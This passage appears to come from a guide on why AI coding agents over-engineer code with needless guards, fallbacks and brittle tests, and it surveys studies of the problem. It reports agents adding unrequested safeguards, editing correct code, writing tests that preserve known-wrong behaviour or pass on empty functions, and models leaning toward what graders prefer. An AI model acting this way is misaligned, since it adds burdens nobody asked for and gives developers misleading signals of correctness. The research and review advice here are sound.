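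An imagined incompatibility can also lead an agent to add much more than a single branch of code. The bit-counting task from Luo and colleagues needed only a two-line change, but an agent that added a fallback for old versions of Python might then add tests for that fallback and a release note.

A fallback to an old version is probably unneeded if the old and new versions arrive in the same change and nothing outside the project uses the old one. With a published library, programs the maintainers can't find may depend on the old behaviour, so a warning period is reasonable unless the maintainers have already decided to break compatibility.

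### Provenance gates

A provenance gate asks where data came from or who approved it. A typical one compares a file's hash with a recorded value:

```python
manifest = json.loads(manifest_path.read_text())
if sha256(data).hexdigest() != manifest["sha256"]:
    raise ValueError("Orders file failed verification")
```

A match proves that the file is the one described in the manifest, not that its contents are correct or current. If the same job writes the file and the manifest to the same folder, anyone who can replace one can replace the other, so the check can detect little beyond accidental damage. A reviewer can judge such a gate by finding out where the expected value comes from. If it comes from the same place as the data, the gate provides almost no evidence of origin.

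A gate can also block legitimate work. Suppose a colleague corrects a misspelt product name in the file by hand. The hash no longer matches and the load stops, so the colleague regenerates the manifest. After this happens a few times, people regenerate it whenever the check fails, without looking at what changed. The check then slows people down and would no longer catch a real problem.

There is less evidence on provenance gates than on exception handling, but they appear in several of Luo and colleagues' situations. Some agents recomputed the entries in an existing manifest or created a second one that somebody would have to maintain. Others added a checksum (a value, such as a hash, used to detect changes) to data that the receiving program already validated, or recertified results that the user had called official. Recertifying can create confusion, because the new calculation may round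 differently and leave the team to work out which of two sets of figures to use.

Checking a file's hash is worthwhile if the file comes from outside, such as a program downloaded from a public mirror, and the expected hash comes directly from the publisher. Someone who tampers with the file on the mirror then can't change the expected hash to match. A digital signature gives the same protection without a separately delivered hash, provided the recipient already has the publisher's genuine key.

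Stricter gates make sense in a security review. OpenAI describes one in which AI agents assess possible vulnerabilities reported by scanners. The agents all work from one fixed version of the source code. Ordinary Python code verifies the files and stops the review if a reported issue is missing, duplicated or unknown. Each of these checks guards against a realistic failure, because the code under review may be hostile and losing one report could mean missing a serious flaw.

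### How repeated refinement adds layers

Repeatedly asking a model to improve its code can produce several of these forms at once. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (June 2025) used GPT-4o to write about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure programs as training data. Two security scanners then checked the supposedly secure versions, and GPT-4o revised them using the scanners' reports. The first round reduced the share of these versions with security problems from 37.4% to 12.7%. Two more rounds reduced it only to 9.4%, and the researchers found that the code had become over-engineered.

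Their example is a short function that runs the `file` command to find out what type of file the user has named. After one round, it still pasted the name into a command line, so an attacker could add commands of their own. After three rounds, the central lines were roughly these:

```python
safe_name = shlex.quote(filename)
result = subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/file", safe_name], check=True, ...)
```

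The second line removes the danger by passing the name directly to the program, without a command shell that could interpret it. The quoting in the first line is therefore redundant, and it also causes a bug. If the file is called `sales report.csv`, the quoting puts quotation marks around the name because of the space. With no shell to remove them, the command looks for a file whose name contains quotation marks and doesn't find it. The later version also has two exception handlers instead of one, and both return the error message as though it were a description of the file.

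In this example, the later rounds fixed a real vulnerability but also added unnecessary layers. A small model trained on the three-round data also did slightly worse than one trained on the one-round data. It solved 36.5% of ordinary programming problems, compared with 38.9%, and 12.2% of its programs in a security test were insecure, compared with 11.4%. Differences this small may be due to chance, and GPT-4o is an old model. The example still shows why it is useful to check what the existing code already does before adding a protection.

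### The nightly file, block by block

The 310-line script from the start contains most of these forms. Each block is unnecessary because of a particular fact about the team's system, and a different fact would justify it:

| Block | Lines | Why the team doesn't need it | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | 70 | The team controls the format, and the load stops if it can't read a row | A supplier produces the file |
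| Hash and manifest checks | 60 | The export job writes both the file and the manifest | The file comes from outside and the hash arrives separately |
| Retries and fallbacks | 45 | The scheduler reports errors and the team can rerun the load | Brief faults are common and nobody is free to rerun the load before the report |
| Locking and atomic writes | 40 | Only one load runs, and the transaction already makes the update atomic | People also start loads by hand, which would justify the lock |
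| Configuration and legacy support | 50 | There is one file format and one table | The team needs to load old files or use the script elsewhere |
| Logging | 20 | The scheduler already reports failures | An auditor needs a record of every load |

One line of logging that records the export date and row count is still worth keeping, because it would help someone trace a wrong figure later. Together with the 25-line load and a three-line date check, it brings the script to 29 lines.

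The date check guards against a failure the team has already experienced. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) offers some support for such checks, based on eight weeks of incident reports from one live system built around AI agents. Thousands of tests and hundreds of checks prevented none of the new incidents, but they stopped 87% from happening again. The first finding is weaker than it sounds, because any failure the checks prevented would never have become an incident. The longest-lasting failures in that system occurred where simple, correct parts met, much like the stale-file failure between the export job and the script.

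## Judging tests that lock in incidental details

Deleting the surplus blocks from the nightly script would improve it, but most of its 38 tests would then fail. Many of them check details the team doesn't care about, such as the wording of an error message, and others check that an unneeded guard exists. An invariant-locking test is one that fixes as permanent a detail that nobody needs to stay the same. Here is an example:

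```python
def test_missing_column(tmp_path):
    path = write_file(tmp_path, "order_id,export_date\n17,2026-03-02\n")
    with pytest.raises(ValueError) as error:
        load(path)
    assert str(error.value) == "Schema validation failed: missing column 'cents'"
```

The test writes a file without the `cents` column and requires the load to stop with a `ValueError` and exactly that message. The team only needs the load to stop. The test fails if someone shortens the message. It also fails if someone deletes the 70 lines of schema validation, even though the 25-line load would still stop because Python would raise a `KeyError` naming the missing column.

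Five kinds of detail often end up in tests this way. A helper's signature is its name and parameters. A snapshot is a saved copy of the output that the test compares with the output of each new run.

| Detail the test fixes | Harmless change that breaks the test | When the detail is a real requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact error wording | Someone makes the message clearer | Another program reads the message |
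| Order of internal calls | Someone swaps two independent steps | The second step relies on the first |
| A private helper's signature | Someone renames a parameter | Code elsewhere turns out to call the helper |
| A snapshot of the whole output | Someone adds a line to the output | Another program needs exactly this output |
| Presence of a guard | Someone removes a check that never triggers | The failure can occur and nothing else handles it |

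### How a detail becomes a requirement

A test doesn't show which of its details somebody asked for. The next agent to edit the code usually has to keep the tests passing, so it has good reason to treat every detail as a requirement.

The nightly script's worst addition was its fallback to an archived file when the export job leaves no file. Suppose one of the 38 tests checks this fallback. A month later, the team asks another agent to simplify the script. The agent deletes the fallback, sees the test fail, and concludes it has broken something, so it restores the fallback, perhaps with a comment warning others not to remove it.

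Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, provide some evidence that agents' tests lock in unneeded code. They took fixes that 18 models had made to Python projects, undid each block of changed code in turn, and counted the block as unneeded if the benchmark's tests still passed. For 271 of the tasks, they also put 1,962 small artificial bugs into the changed code. The tests added by the agents failed on 73.2% of the bugs in needed code and 31.2% of those in unneeded code.

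That figure probably overstates the problem, because some of the "unneeded" code may have been useful in ways the benchmark didn't test. By the same measure, a third of the code blocks in developers' own fixes were unneeded. Goel and colleagues also didn't ask a second agent to edit the code, so we don't know how often agents restore such code.

A test can even lock in an error. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues examined 675 sessions in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests inside Codex (*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, 2026). In 75 of them (11.1%), the final tests had a faulty standard of correctness. Some preserved behaviour that the agent had recognised as wrong, some accepted whatever the program output for malformed input, and others had assertions too weak to establish anything.

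### A two-part trial

A reviewer can judge any test by trying two changes to the code:

1. Change an incidental detail. The test should still pass.
2. Insert a real fault. The test should fail.

| | Fails when there is a real fault | Passes despite a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| Passes after a harmless change | Keep it | Strengthen or delete it |
| Fails after a harmless change | Loosen it | Delete it |

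The missing-column test needs loosening. It fails when someone rewords the error message, but it would also catch a real fault, such as code that treats a missing column as zero and continues. A better version would require only that the load stops and leaves the table unchanged.

The second part keeps the reviewer from loosening a test too far. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates completion scripts, which let users finish commands with the Tab key. Claude Opus 5 tested the script for the Elvish command shell by checking only that it was long and mentioned the program's commands. Those checks still pass after any change of wording, but they also passed when the program produced a script for Zsh, a different shell.

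The simplest fault to insert is to make a function do nothing. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, GPT-5.4 had to write a test for a function that handles incoming mail. The model's test checked that the function returned 0, that a certain call never happened and that there were still two messages. When the benchmark replaced the function's body with `return 0`, all three checks passed.

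For a bug fix, the fault already exists, so the reviewer can undo the fix and check that the new test fails. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, applied this check to tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written while building a program called Extractor. With the accompanying code change undone, 96.6% of these tests failed as they should. The figures for Django and Pandas, two long-established projects with mainly human-written tests, were 97.7% and 95.4%. The check is too easy to pass when the change adds a new function, because undoing the change removes the function that the test calls.

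The first part requires more judgement because the reviewer has to decide which details are incidental. Tests of internal calls usually rely on mocks, which are stand-ins for real components that can record how the program uses them. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) finds that coding agents are more likely than other contributors to add mocks, and warns that such tests may be poor at checking how real components work together.

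Sometimes a test should check an internal call. One Django test described by Leith checks that the program opens a file exactly once. This seemingly needless restriction guards against a time-of-check to time-of-use bug like the one in the lock-file example. The program avoids the bug by opening the file directly, without first checking that it exists.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing automates the second part of the trial. A tool makes a copy of the program with one small change, such as `==` in place of `!=`, and runs the tests on it. The altered copy is a mutant. If any test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant, and if they all pass, it has "survived". After trying many mutants, the tool calculates a score:

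```
mutation score = mutants killed / mutants tested
```

One mutant of the nightly script's three-line date check reverses the comparison, so the script rejects today's file and accepts yesterday's. Any test that loads a current file kills this mutant. Another mutant deletes the check, and only a test that supplies a stale file can kill it.

According to *Teralizer* (2025), mutation testing assumes that real faults are small departures from a correct program and that tests able to catch simple faults also catch more complex ones. The 310-line script doesn't fit the first assumption, because its main fault is a missing date check and a mutation tool can only alter code that exists. The 38 tests could kill every mutant while the script kept loading yesterday's orders.

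Mutation testing also doesn't detect tests that lock in incidental details, and those tests can even raise the score. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool makes 100 mutants from the script's 285 surplus lines and 20 from the 25-line load. The tests kill 90 of the mutants in the surplus lines and 12 of those in the load, for a score of 102/120, or 85%. If the team then deletes the surplus lines and their tests, the score falls to 12/20, or 60%, although the team has lost no useful protection. The eight surviving mutants in the load are more informative than either percentage, because each may reveal a possible fault there that no test would catch.

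Leith also warns that no particular score corresponds to a known level of protection against real faults. One Extractor test killed 57% of the mutants of the code it was written for but never checked how the function handled lower-case words. Low scores were still useful for choosing which tests to inspect. Of 42 low-scoring Extractor tests, five had real defects, while the 25 highest-scoring tests had none.

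### The nightly script's 38 tests

The two-part trial sorts the 38 tests into three groups:

| Tests | What they check | After a harmless change | After a fault that matters to the team | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Wording and internal calls | Fail | Mostly pass | Delete, unless someone relies on the detail |
| 15 | Guards the team doesn't need | Fail if the guard goes | Pass | Delete together with the guards |
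| 3 | What the script loaded | Pass | Fail | Keep |

The 15 guard tests are the hardest to judge. They fail when someone breaks a guard, but that satisfies the second part of the trial only if the program needs the guard. Otherwise, breaking it isn't a real fault. The reviewer therefore has to use the four questions from earlier to decide whether to keep the guard, and then keep or remove the test along with it.

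The three useful tests check that the right rows reach the table, that a second load replaces the first one's rows instead of adding to them, and that an unreadable row leaves the old table intact. The stale-file case belongs with them, but none of the 38 tests covers it. The team can add it along with the date check:

```python
def test_stale_file(db, tmp_path):
    before = rows(db)
    path = orders_file(tmp_path, export_date="2026-03-01")
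    with pytest.raises(Exception):
        load(path, db, expected_date="2026-03-02")
    assert rows(db) == before
```

This test still passes if someone rewords the error or reorganises the script, and it fails if someone removes the date check. It would also pass if a bug stopped every load, but the test that loads a normal file would catch that. The 29-line script ends up with four tests.

### How strong agents' tests are

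The nightly script is a made-up example, but several studies from 2026 measure the strength of real tests written by agents. Pasternak and colleagues removed the developers' tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and asked three agents to write new ones. They compared both sets on the same mutants and measured how many tests still passed when every function did nothing.

| Who wrote the tests | Mutation score | Average tests per project | Tests that pass on empty functions |
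|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 81.8% | 299 | 13.5% |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 77.6% | 162 | 12.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.4% | 47 | 8.1% |
| The projects' developers | 62.5% | 263 | 10.7% |

All three agents outscored the developers, although Codex's lead almost disappeared in the largest projects. Claude Code wrote more than six times as many tests as Codex and scored about nine points higher. The developers' average number of tests is misleading, because their Python projects averaged 679 tests each, compared with 49 in C++ and 60 in Rust.

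The agents did much worse in Egashira and colleagues' benchmark, where they get a detailed description of a command-line program, but not its code, and have to write a complete set of tests. Each mutant breaks a single requirement in the description. Claude Opus 5 killed 55.5% of the mutants, GPT-6 Astra 50.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.7%. The tests were mostly correct, but they often omitted combinations of inputs. For example, one program had to accept several files at once, and a mutant ignored every file after the first. Sol tested the command with only one file, so the mutant survived.

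Letting Sol also run a correct version of the program raised its score only to 38.1%. The gap between the two studies may have more to do with their mutants, since a random change to a central line is easier to notice than the loss of one requirement among hundreds.

Neither study measures how many tests would break after a harmless change. Leith comes closest, using a rubric to judge whether each test checks an outcome or an incidental detail of the implementation. None of the 298 Extractor tests had a serious or moderate problem of this kind. The most common flaw, found in 43 tests, was an assertion that checked too little.

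This is good evidence that a recent model can write tests that don't depend on internal details. However, it comes from one program, which Leith developed, and AI agents did the scoring, while people verified only the critical defects. The rubric would probably also approve a test for an unneeded guard, because the error the guard raises is an observable outcome.

### Luu's experiments with testing methods

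If agents often write weak or unnecessary tests, an obvious remedy is to tell them how to test. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Dan Luu tried this in August 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Each agent had to implement Zstd, a data compression format, in Rust from its published specification. Hidden tests then checked the finished program.

The groups differed only in a short addition to the prompt, which had 26 variants, including one with no addition, which Luu calls Default. Most of the others named a testing method, a tool or a way of proving code correct, and one read "Make no mistakes". Four more groups had access to a skill, a file of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. Luu ran each of the 30 conditions 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at extra-high effort, for a total of 4,800 runs.

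Default produced many worthless unit tests, yet it was among the best conditions. When an instruction named a method, the agents mostly wrote their usual tests or used the method superficially:

- Test-driven development means writing a failing test before the code that makes it pass. Agents with this instruction wrote twice as many tests, but their programs were correct less often than Default's.
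- Agents told to use Rust's built-in test framework also wrote more tests, twice as many at medium effort, with no gain in correctness.
- Agents told to use mutation testing rarely did any.
- Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of random inputs. Most of the agents' inputs were invalid, so the program rejected them straight away. Only 10 of the 160 runs generated structured inputs, and half of those found real bugs.

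Many of the tests failed the second part of the trial. Zstd reads some data in reverse, and agents often got the direction wrong. Some agents tested this with data that was the same in both directions, which is like testing a function that reverses words on the word "level". Others used four identical streams to test a feature that handles four streams of data, so the test couldn't detect streams in the wrong order.

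An agent using Alloy, a tool for checking abstract models of a design, reported that a number might grow too large for 8 bits. It added a guard against this, although Luu notes that the actual program used 64-bit numbers, so the problem could not occur.

A short skill that Luu wrote in a couple of minutes scored best. Its instructions were to list likely mistakes and choose checks whose results would differ if the mistake were present, which is close to the second part of the trial. But the skill didn't work as intended. Agents identified the reversed data as a risk but did no better at getting it right, and one still tested it with a palindrome. Luu cautions against taking the exact ranking seriously because many differences were small enough to be chance.

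In November, Luu, in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, repeated the experiment with a newer model. The Zstd task had become too easy to distinguish between methods:

| Model and effort | Average cost per run | Runs that passed every hidden test | Cost per fully correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | $3.50 | 63% | $5.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | $5.50 | 77% | $7.14 |
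| GPT-6 Astra, medium | $1.00 | Over 99% | About $1.00 |

Astra also used the methods more effectively. For instance, its fuzzing used structured inputs and found non-obvious bugs. Luu therefore tried two harder tasks. The first was to implement IMAP, a protocol for reading email, with 80 runs per condition. Default did well again, and the conditions that beat it also cost more.

The second was to recreate Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. This took about 14 rounds of work per run and cost roughly $90,000 at list prices for 25 runs per condition. No condition passed all the hidden tests, but many methods now outperformed Default. Test-driven development did worse again. Luu thinks it plausible that many of the gains are real, but also plausible that the 25 Default runs were unlucky.

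In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes spending a decade at a hardware company that had no unit tests and relied on randomly generated tests instead. This unusual background may explain why Luu judged the agents' unit tests so harshly, but the hidden tests measured correctness independently of Luu's preferences.

### Asking for fewer tests or a named method

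These experiments are a reason not to rely on a one-line instruction that names a method. With Sol, such instructions mostly wasted effort. With Astra, many may have helped, so advice based on the August results could have been out of date by November. Test-driven development did poorly with both models. Its many small tests can't fully explain this, because the built-in framework also encouraged small tests and didn't show the same weakness on Pandoc.

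The experiments don't show that worthless tests are harmless, because Luu measured whether new programs were correct. Tests that lock in incidental details do most of their harm later, when somebody tries to change a working program.

Simply asking for fewer tests could remove valuable checks. In Egashira and colleagues' benchmark, Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference set contained and missed most of the mutants (artificial bugs), while Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer and caught many more. Goel and colleagues found that the tests agents added caught 22.7% of the mutants that the benchmark's own tests missed.

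This could easily happen with the nightly script. If an agent kept 10 of the 38 tests at random, the chance of losing all three useful ones would be (28 × 27 × 26) / (38 × 37 × 36), or about 39%. An agent wouldn't choose at random, but an instruction to write fewer tests gives it no reason to prefer those three.

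## Why models write too many safeguards

Nobody asks for most of the surplus checks and tests that coding agents add. Researchers and developers have proposed six explanations, which could all be true at once. Experiments provide evidence on four: the rewards used in training, a habit of making changes, missing context, and prompts that ask for robustness. The other two, how agents respond to errors and the order in which they work, rest mostly on developers' experience.

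### Training that rewards passing tests

Karpathy blamed reinforcement learning for the lengths models go to in avoiding exceptions. More specifically, *Good Software Doesn’t Double Check* suggests that models learn to add as many checks as possible because training rewards code that works and doesn't penalize its length.

In a common form of this training, a model writes several solutions to the same task and a program runs tests on each. A solution scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the solutions that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. A 25-line solution and a 310-line solution that both pass get the same score.

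Suppose, using invented figures, that the plain version of the nightly script passes its tests 90% of the time and the guarded version 92%, perhaps because a fallback sometimes keeps the program running when a test only checks that it finishes. If each of the 285 extra lines costs *c*, the average scores are:

```
plain version:    0.90
guarded version:  0.92 − 285c
```

Training favours the guarded version when there is no penalty for length, and continues to until the penalty per line, *c*, reaches about 0.00007. At *c* = 0.0001, the guarded version scores 0.8915, which is lower than the unguarded version's score.

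So a tiny penalty would be enough, but it would also apply to useful lines. If no test supplies a stale file, the three-line date check never improves the score, and training would remove it along with the surplus guards. This may partly explain why models that write surplus guards also omit necessary ones. Nogueira and colleagues found weak input handling and missing boundary checks. A general tendency to caution wouldn't explain these faults, but training on tests that rarely probe for them might.

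AI companies disclose little about the rewards they use to train models, and at least one rewards more than passing tests. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train GPT-5-Codex to match human style and preferences for code changes, follow instructions precisely, and keep running tests until they pass, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025). The document doesn't give the weight of each aim. Anthropic warns developers that Claude can focus too heavily on making tests pass, at the expense of more general solutions.

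The best evidence comes from smaller open models that researchers can train themselves. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, trained three Qwen models to repair programs with a one-line bug, then asked them to fix 1,512 programs that had no bug. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, counted how often a model's repair worked and changed no more than the reference solution did. Both teams compared a reward for passing tests with one that also discouraged unnecessary edits:

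| Study and model | Desired result | Before training | Tests only | Tests and edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Leaves correct code alone | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| The same, 9 billion | Leaves correct code alone | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| The same, 27 billion | Leaves correct code alone | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |
| Ke and colleagues, 7 billion, Python | Working, minimal repair | 60.7% | 47.4% | 81.6% |
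| The same, Verilog (a language for designing circuits) | Working, minimal repair | 36.7% | 8.5% | 68.1% |

In experiments by Ke and colleagues, rewarding models only for passing tests produced more working repairs but made the desired result rarer in all five cases. The two trained versions differed only in their reward, so the reward must have caused the difference between them.

These studies measure edit size, though, and a large edit may contain no safeguards. The results on edit size are also mixed. During training on tests alone, the average edit by Zhan and colleagues' smallest model grew from about four lines to eight. On new buggy programs, however, that model edited slightly fewer lines than before training (13.8 against 15.3), as did the 9-billion-parameter model.

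It is also unclear whether longer code passes more often, as it does in the invented figures. Before training, smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass, with a correlation of 0.13–0.14. Surplus code may grow simply because nothing in the reward limits it.

Training could also encourage caution indirectly, if models learn what graders like. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents about coding style. In one set, graders preferred a certain style and users or developers preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. Across 14 coding evaluations, copies of later versions leaned further towards the style that graders supposedly preferred.

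Defensive coding was one of the three styles, but the reported trend averages its results with those of two harmless styles, such as using double quotation marks. The experiment suggests that models could learn to add unnecessary guards if graders favor them, but it doesn't show that real graders do.

### A habit of making changes

Agents may also add code because they treat every request as a reason to change something. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) with their FixedBench benchmark. They took 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and applied the correct fix to each project before the agent started. The right response was to leave the code alone, although the agent could still add tests or documentation. The five models tested, all from late 2025 or early 2026, changed the code unnecessarily in 35–65% of cases.

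Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models. The figures show how often each correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

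Reproducing a bug means making it happen again, which is impossible once someone has fixed it. With each of the last two instructions, Sonnet recognised in about 80% of runs that the bug was gone. But it left the code alone far more often when the instruction presented "no change" as an acceptable outcome. Otherwise, it often edited code it had already found to be correct. The 80% figure is approximate because another AI model classified the runs, and human reviewers disagreed with about a fifth of its labels.

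Of the runs in which Sonnet received only the bug report and made unnecessary edits, 87.1% included a fix for a similar problem that the report didn't mention, and 47.1% included a change that didn't affect the program's behavior.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from training tasks, nearly all of which require a change. Zhan and colleagues' results show that this can't be the only cause. Every program they used for training contained a bug and so required a change, yet one reward made the models edit correct code more often and the other made them edit it less often.

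Another FixedBench experiment also complicates the idea of a general habit. In 150 tasks, the project contained a faulty fix by a weaker model, so the agent needed to change the code. Without added instructions, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in roughly three-quarters of these tasks, more often than when the code was correct. An agent with a general habit of editing would have changed the faulty code too. The tasks were hard, and both models solved only about a quarter of them even without the faulty fix. Still, the result suggests that agents are poor at judging whether a fix works, and that a plausible fix can keep them from making changes.

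Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, looked at code that needs a change, but only a very small one. They planted one or two bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. In half the tasks it was a change to a single token, meaning one word or symbol. For each working repair, they calculated the excess edit:

```
excess edit = share of tokens the model changed
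            − share of tokens the smallest repair changes
```

If a 100-token function needs one token replaced and the model replaces 21, the excess is 0.20. The average excess across 50 combinations of models and settings was 0.195. In one task, GPT-5.4 responded to an off-by-one error by replacing five lines with 60, including input validation, type conversion and special treatment of missing values. The rewritten function passed the same five tests as the one-line repair.

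This study links large edits to unneeded safeguards. GPT-5.5 classified 8,195 working repairs by five leading models, and about a quarter of them added broad validation, checks or fallbacks. Among the 530 repairs with the most excess editing, 64.2% did, or 53.0% when GPT-5.5's own repairs are excluded. Of the same 530, 63.2% solved the whole task again in a different way, including many that also added safeguards.

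Zhu and colleagues found that both instructions and rewards affect how much models over-edit. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request reduced the average excess to 0.131 and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points. They also trained a small Qwen model with different rewards. On kinds of bug absent from its training, its excess was 0.189 when the reward depended only on correctness and 0.050 when larger edits also lowered the reward. The model trained with the second reward also repaired slightly more programs.

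More reasoning doesn't reliably keep models from changing too much code. GPT-5.4 mini left correct code alone in 61.5% of FixedBench runs at its lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at its highest, a difference that could be due to chance. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, reasoning made some models' repairs smaller and others' larger.

### Missing context

An agent usually has access to only part of the system it is changing. That part may not show which programs call a function, what values they pass or why a constraint exists. If a function takes a date from a program in another repository, the agent may be unable to check whether the date is ever missing, so adding a guard is reasonable given the information it has.

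Missing context also gives an agent a reason to keep existing code. Chesterton's fence is the principle that people shouldn't remove something until they know why it is there. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, an undated post on the blog Perhaps worth considering, argues that coding agents follow this principle without the memory it requires. An agent that starts each session from scratch rarely knows why anything exists, so it assumes everything has a purpose. For example, it might add a fallback to preserve a feature the developer added yesterday and now wants to replace.

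Constraints accumulate because each session can add them but rarely removes any. Suppose one agent limits product codes to eight characters because every code in its sample had eight. The next agent adds a converter to shorten longer codes, and a third writes tests for the converter. None of them detects that the limit was an accident. To remove it safely, someone now has to work out whether anything depends on the limit, the converter or the tests. According to the blog post, large organisations have the same problem when staff change often, but people could never create it this quickly.

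The post includes no measurements, but FixedBench provides some evidence on missing context. In the main experiment, agents could run the tests immediately and read the project's history, where the latest entry was the fix. Gloaguen and colleagues repeated the experiment without the history and made the agents set up the software themselves. The share of runs in which Sonnet left correct code alone fell from 65.0% to 50.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini's share fell from 60.5% to 52.5%. When the project instead came with a test showing that the bug was gone, the figures rose to 72.7% and 70.0%.

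The information a model has therefore matters, but even with that test, the two models changed correct code in more than a quarter of runs. Luo and colleagues likewise found that the agent did unnecessary defensive work even when it had the fact it needed to decide correctly.

Models may also lack context because they don't look for it. Sonnet consulted the project's history in 63.8% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone, but in only 31.4% of those where it made unnecessary edits. This correlation doesn't prove that checking the history prevented the edits, but it suggests that the agent could have found some of the missing context.

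### Repairing each failure where it appears

A program often crashes in a different part of the code from the mistake that caused the crash. Suppose a nightly export occasionally writes an order without a price, and the sales report crashes when adding up the prices. An agent that sees only the error message may add a guard that makes the report skip those orders. The next week, the same orders crash the invoicing code, so the agent adds a second guard there. If ten functions use the price, the program could end up with ten guards, when correcting the export would have made them all unnecessary.

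*The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) describes this pattern of answering a local failure with a local defence. Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, argues that the right fix for important stored data is usually to make malformed data impossible to write. In Ronacher's experience, models rarely produce such a design without a lot of steering, and even when they do, they still write handlers for the errors it rules out.

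The "loop" of the title is a harness that keeps an agent working after it has declared a task done. The harness may continue the session, start a new one or pass the task to another machine. Ronacher worries that every round can add another small defence, which makes the system look more robust while it becomes harder to understand. Ronacher preferred the code that agents wrote in autumn 2025, when people intervened more often, to what newer agents produce after working alone for half an hour or more.

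That comparison is explicitly a matter of taste. Ronacher also reports that loops work astonishingly well for jobs such as translating a program into another language, trying out ways to make it faster, or scanning it for security flaws. In most of these jobs, the agent transforms existing code or writes code that nobody intends to keep.

Users can encourage local repair too. *Good Software Doesn’t Double Check* describes people who paste in one error message after another without considering what they want the program to do. An agent that receives only error messages is likely to treat each one as a separate task.

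Measurements from *SlopCodeBench*, where agents extend their own programs over a series of tasks, fit this account. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of runs. The average number of functions with at least ten branches or other decision points increased from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because each of seven options had its own nearly identical pair of branches.

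However, programs naturally become more complicated as they gain features, and branches that process options aren't safeguards. The figures show that agents keep adding code locally without reorganising the program, but they don't show that failures prompted the additions.

Zhu and colleagues also found that mistakes in list positions led to larger excess edits than average, at 0.244. They suggest that such a one-token mistake can look like a sign of missing checks or unsafe access to the list, so the model adds safeguards to the whole function when it only needs to correct a number. Excess edits were largest, at 0.353, for mistakes in where a slice of a list begins or ends, but only three of the 400 tasks contained one.

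Local repair can't explain every surplus guard. The agent in the nightly-file example wrote all 310 lines before anything had failed.

### Writing error handling too early

Some developers who review agents' changes blame the excess safeguards on the order in which agents work. Agents often build a feature layer by layer, starting with the database code, then the services, validation and user interface. They write error handling for each layer before the feature has worked once from end to end. Until then, nobody knows which errors will occur, where the program will raise them or what the user should see, so the agent has to guess.

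The alternative is to build a narrow version that works from start to finish, run it, and add handling for the failures that appear. For the nightly script, that would mean running the 25-line load first. One run without an input file would have shown that the load stops and the scheduler sends its email, so there was no reason to add retries or the harmful fallback to an archived file.

If this explanation is right, many of the handlers that agents write should cover failures that nobody has seen. Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests run few of the error-handling lines that agents add. That is consistent with the explanation, but the study didn't record when the agents wrote those lines. A direct test would have to compare agents that do the same task in different orders.

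The advice to wait for failures works best when the failures are frequent, visible and minor. A team shouldn't wait until someone breaks into its server before checking user input, or until a customer pays twice before making payments safe to retry.

### Prompts that ask for robustness

Sometimes the model is following instructions. A company's standing rules may call for "robust, production-ready code" with "comprehensive error handling", and a model that takes these words literally will add guards even to a script meant to run once. The person who complains about the result may not have written the rules or know they exist.

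Anthropic's guide includes a sample prompt with an instruction not to add error handling for situations that can't happen. Another sample prompt, meant to stop Claude from writing code that works only for the tests, ends with a request for a solution that is "robust, maintainable, and extendable". Each makes sense for its purpose, but a developer who copies both leaves the model to decide how much protection "robust" requires.

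Instructions written for an older model can make a newer one overdo what they ask for. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 checks its own work well without a reminder, so verification instructions written for earlier models can make it check too much. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to standing instructions than their predecessors did, so emphatic wording that once compensated for a model's reluctance to use a tool can make these models use the tool too often.

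FixedBench shows that wording can have a large effect. Even when agents had no project history and had to set up the software themselves, permission to change nothing raised the rate of correctly leaving code alone to 72.9% for Sonnet and 85.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. However, it also made both models more likely to leave a faulty fix in place.

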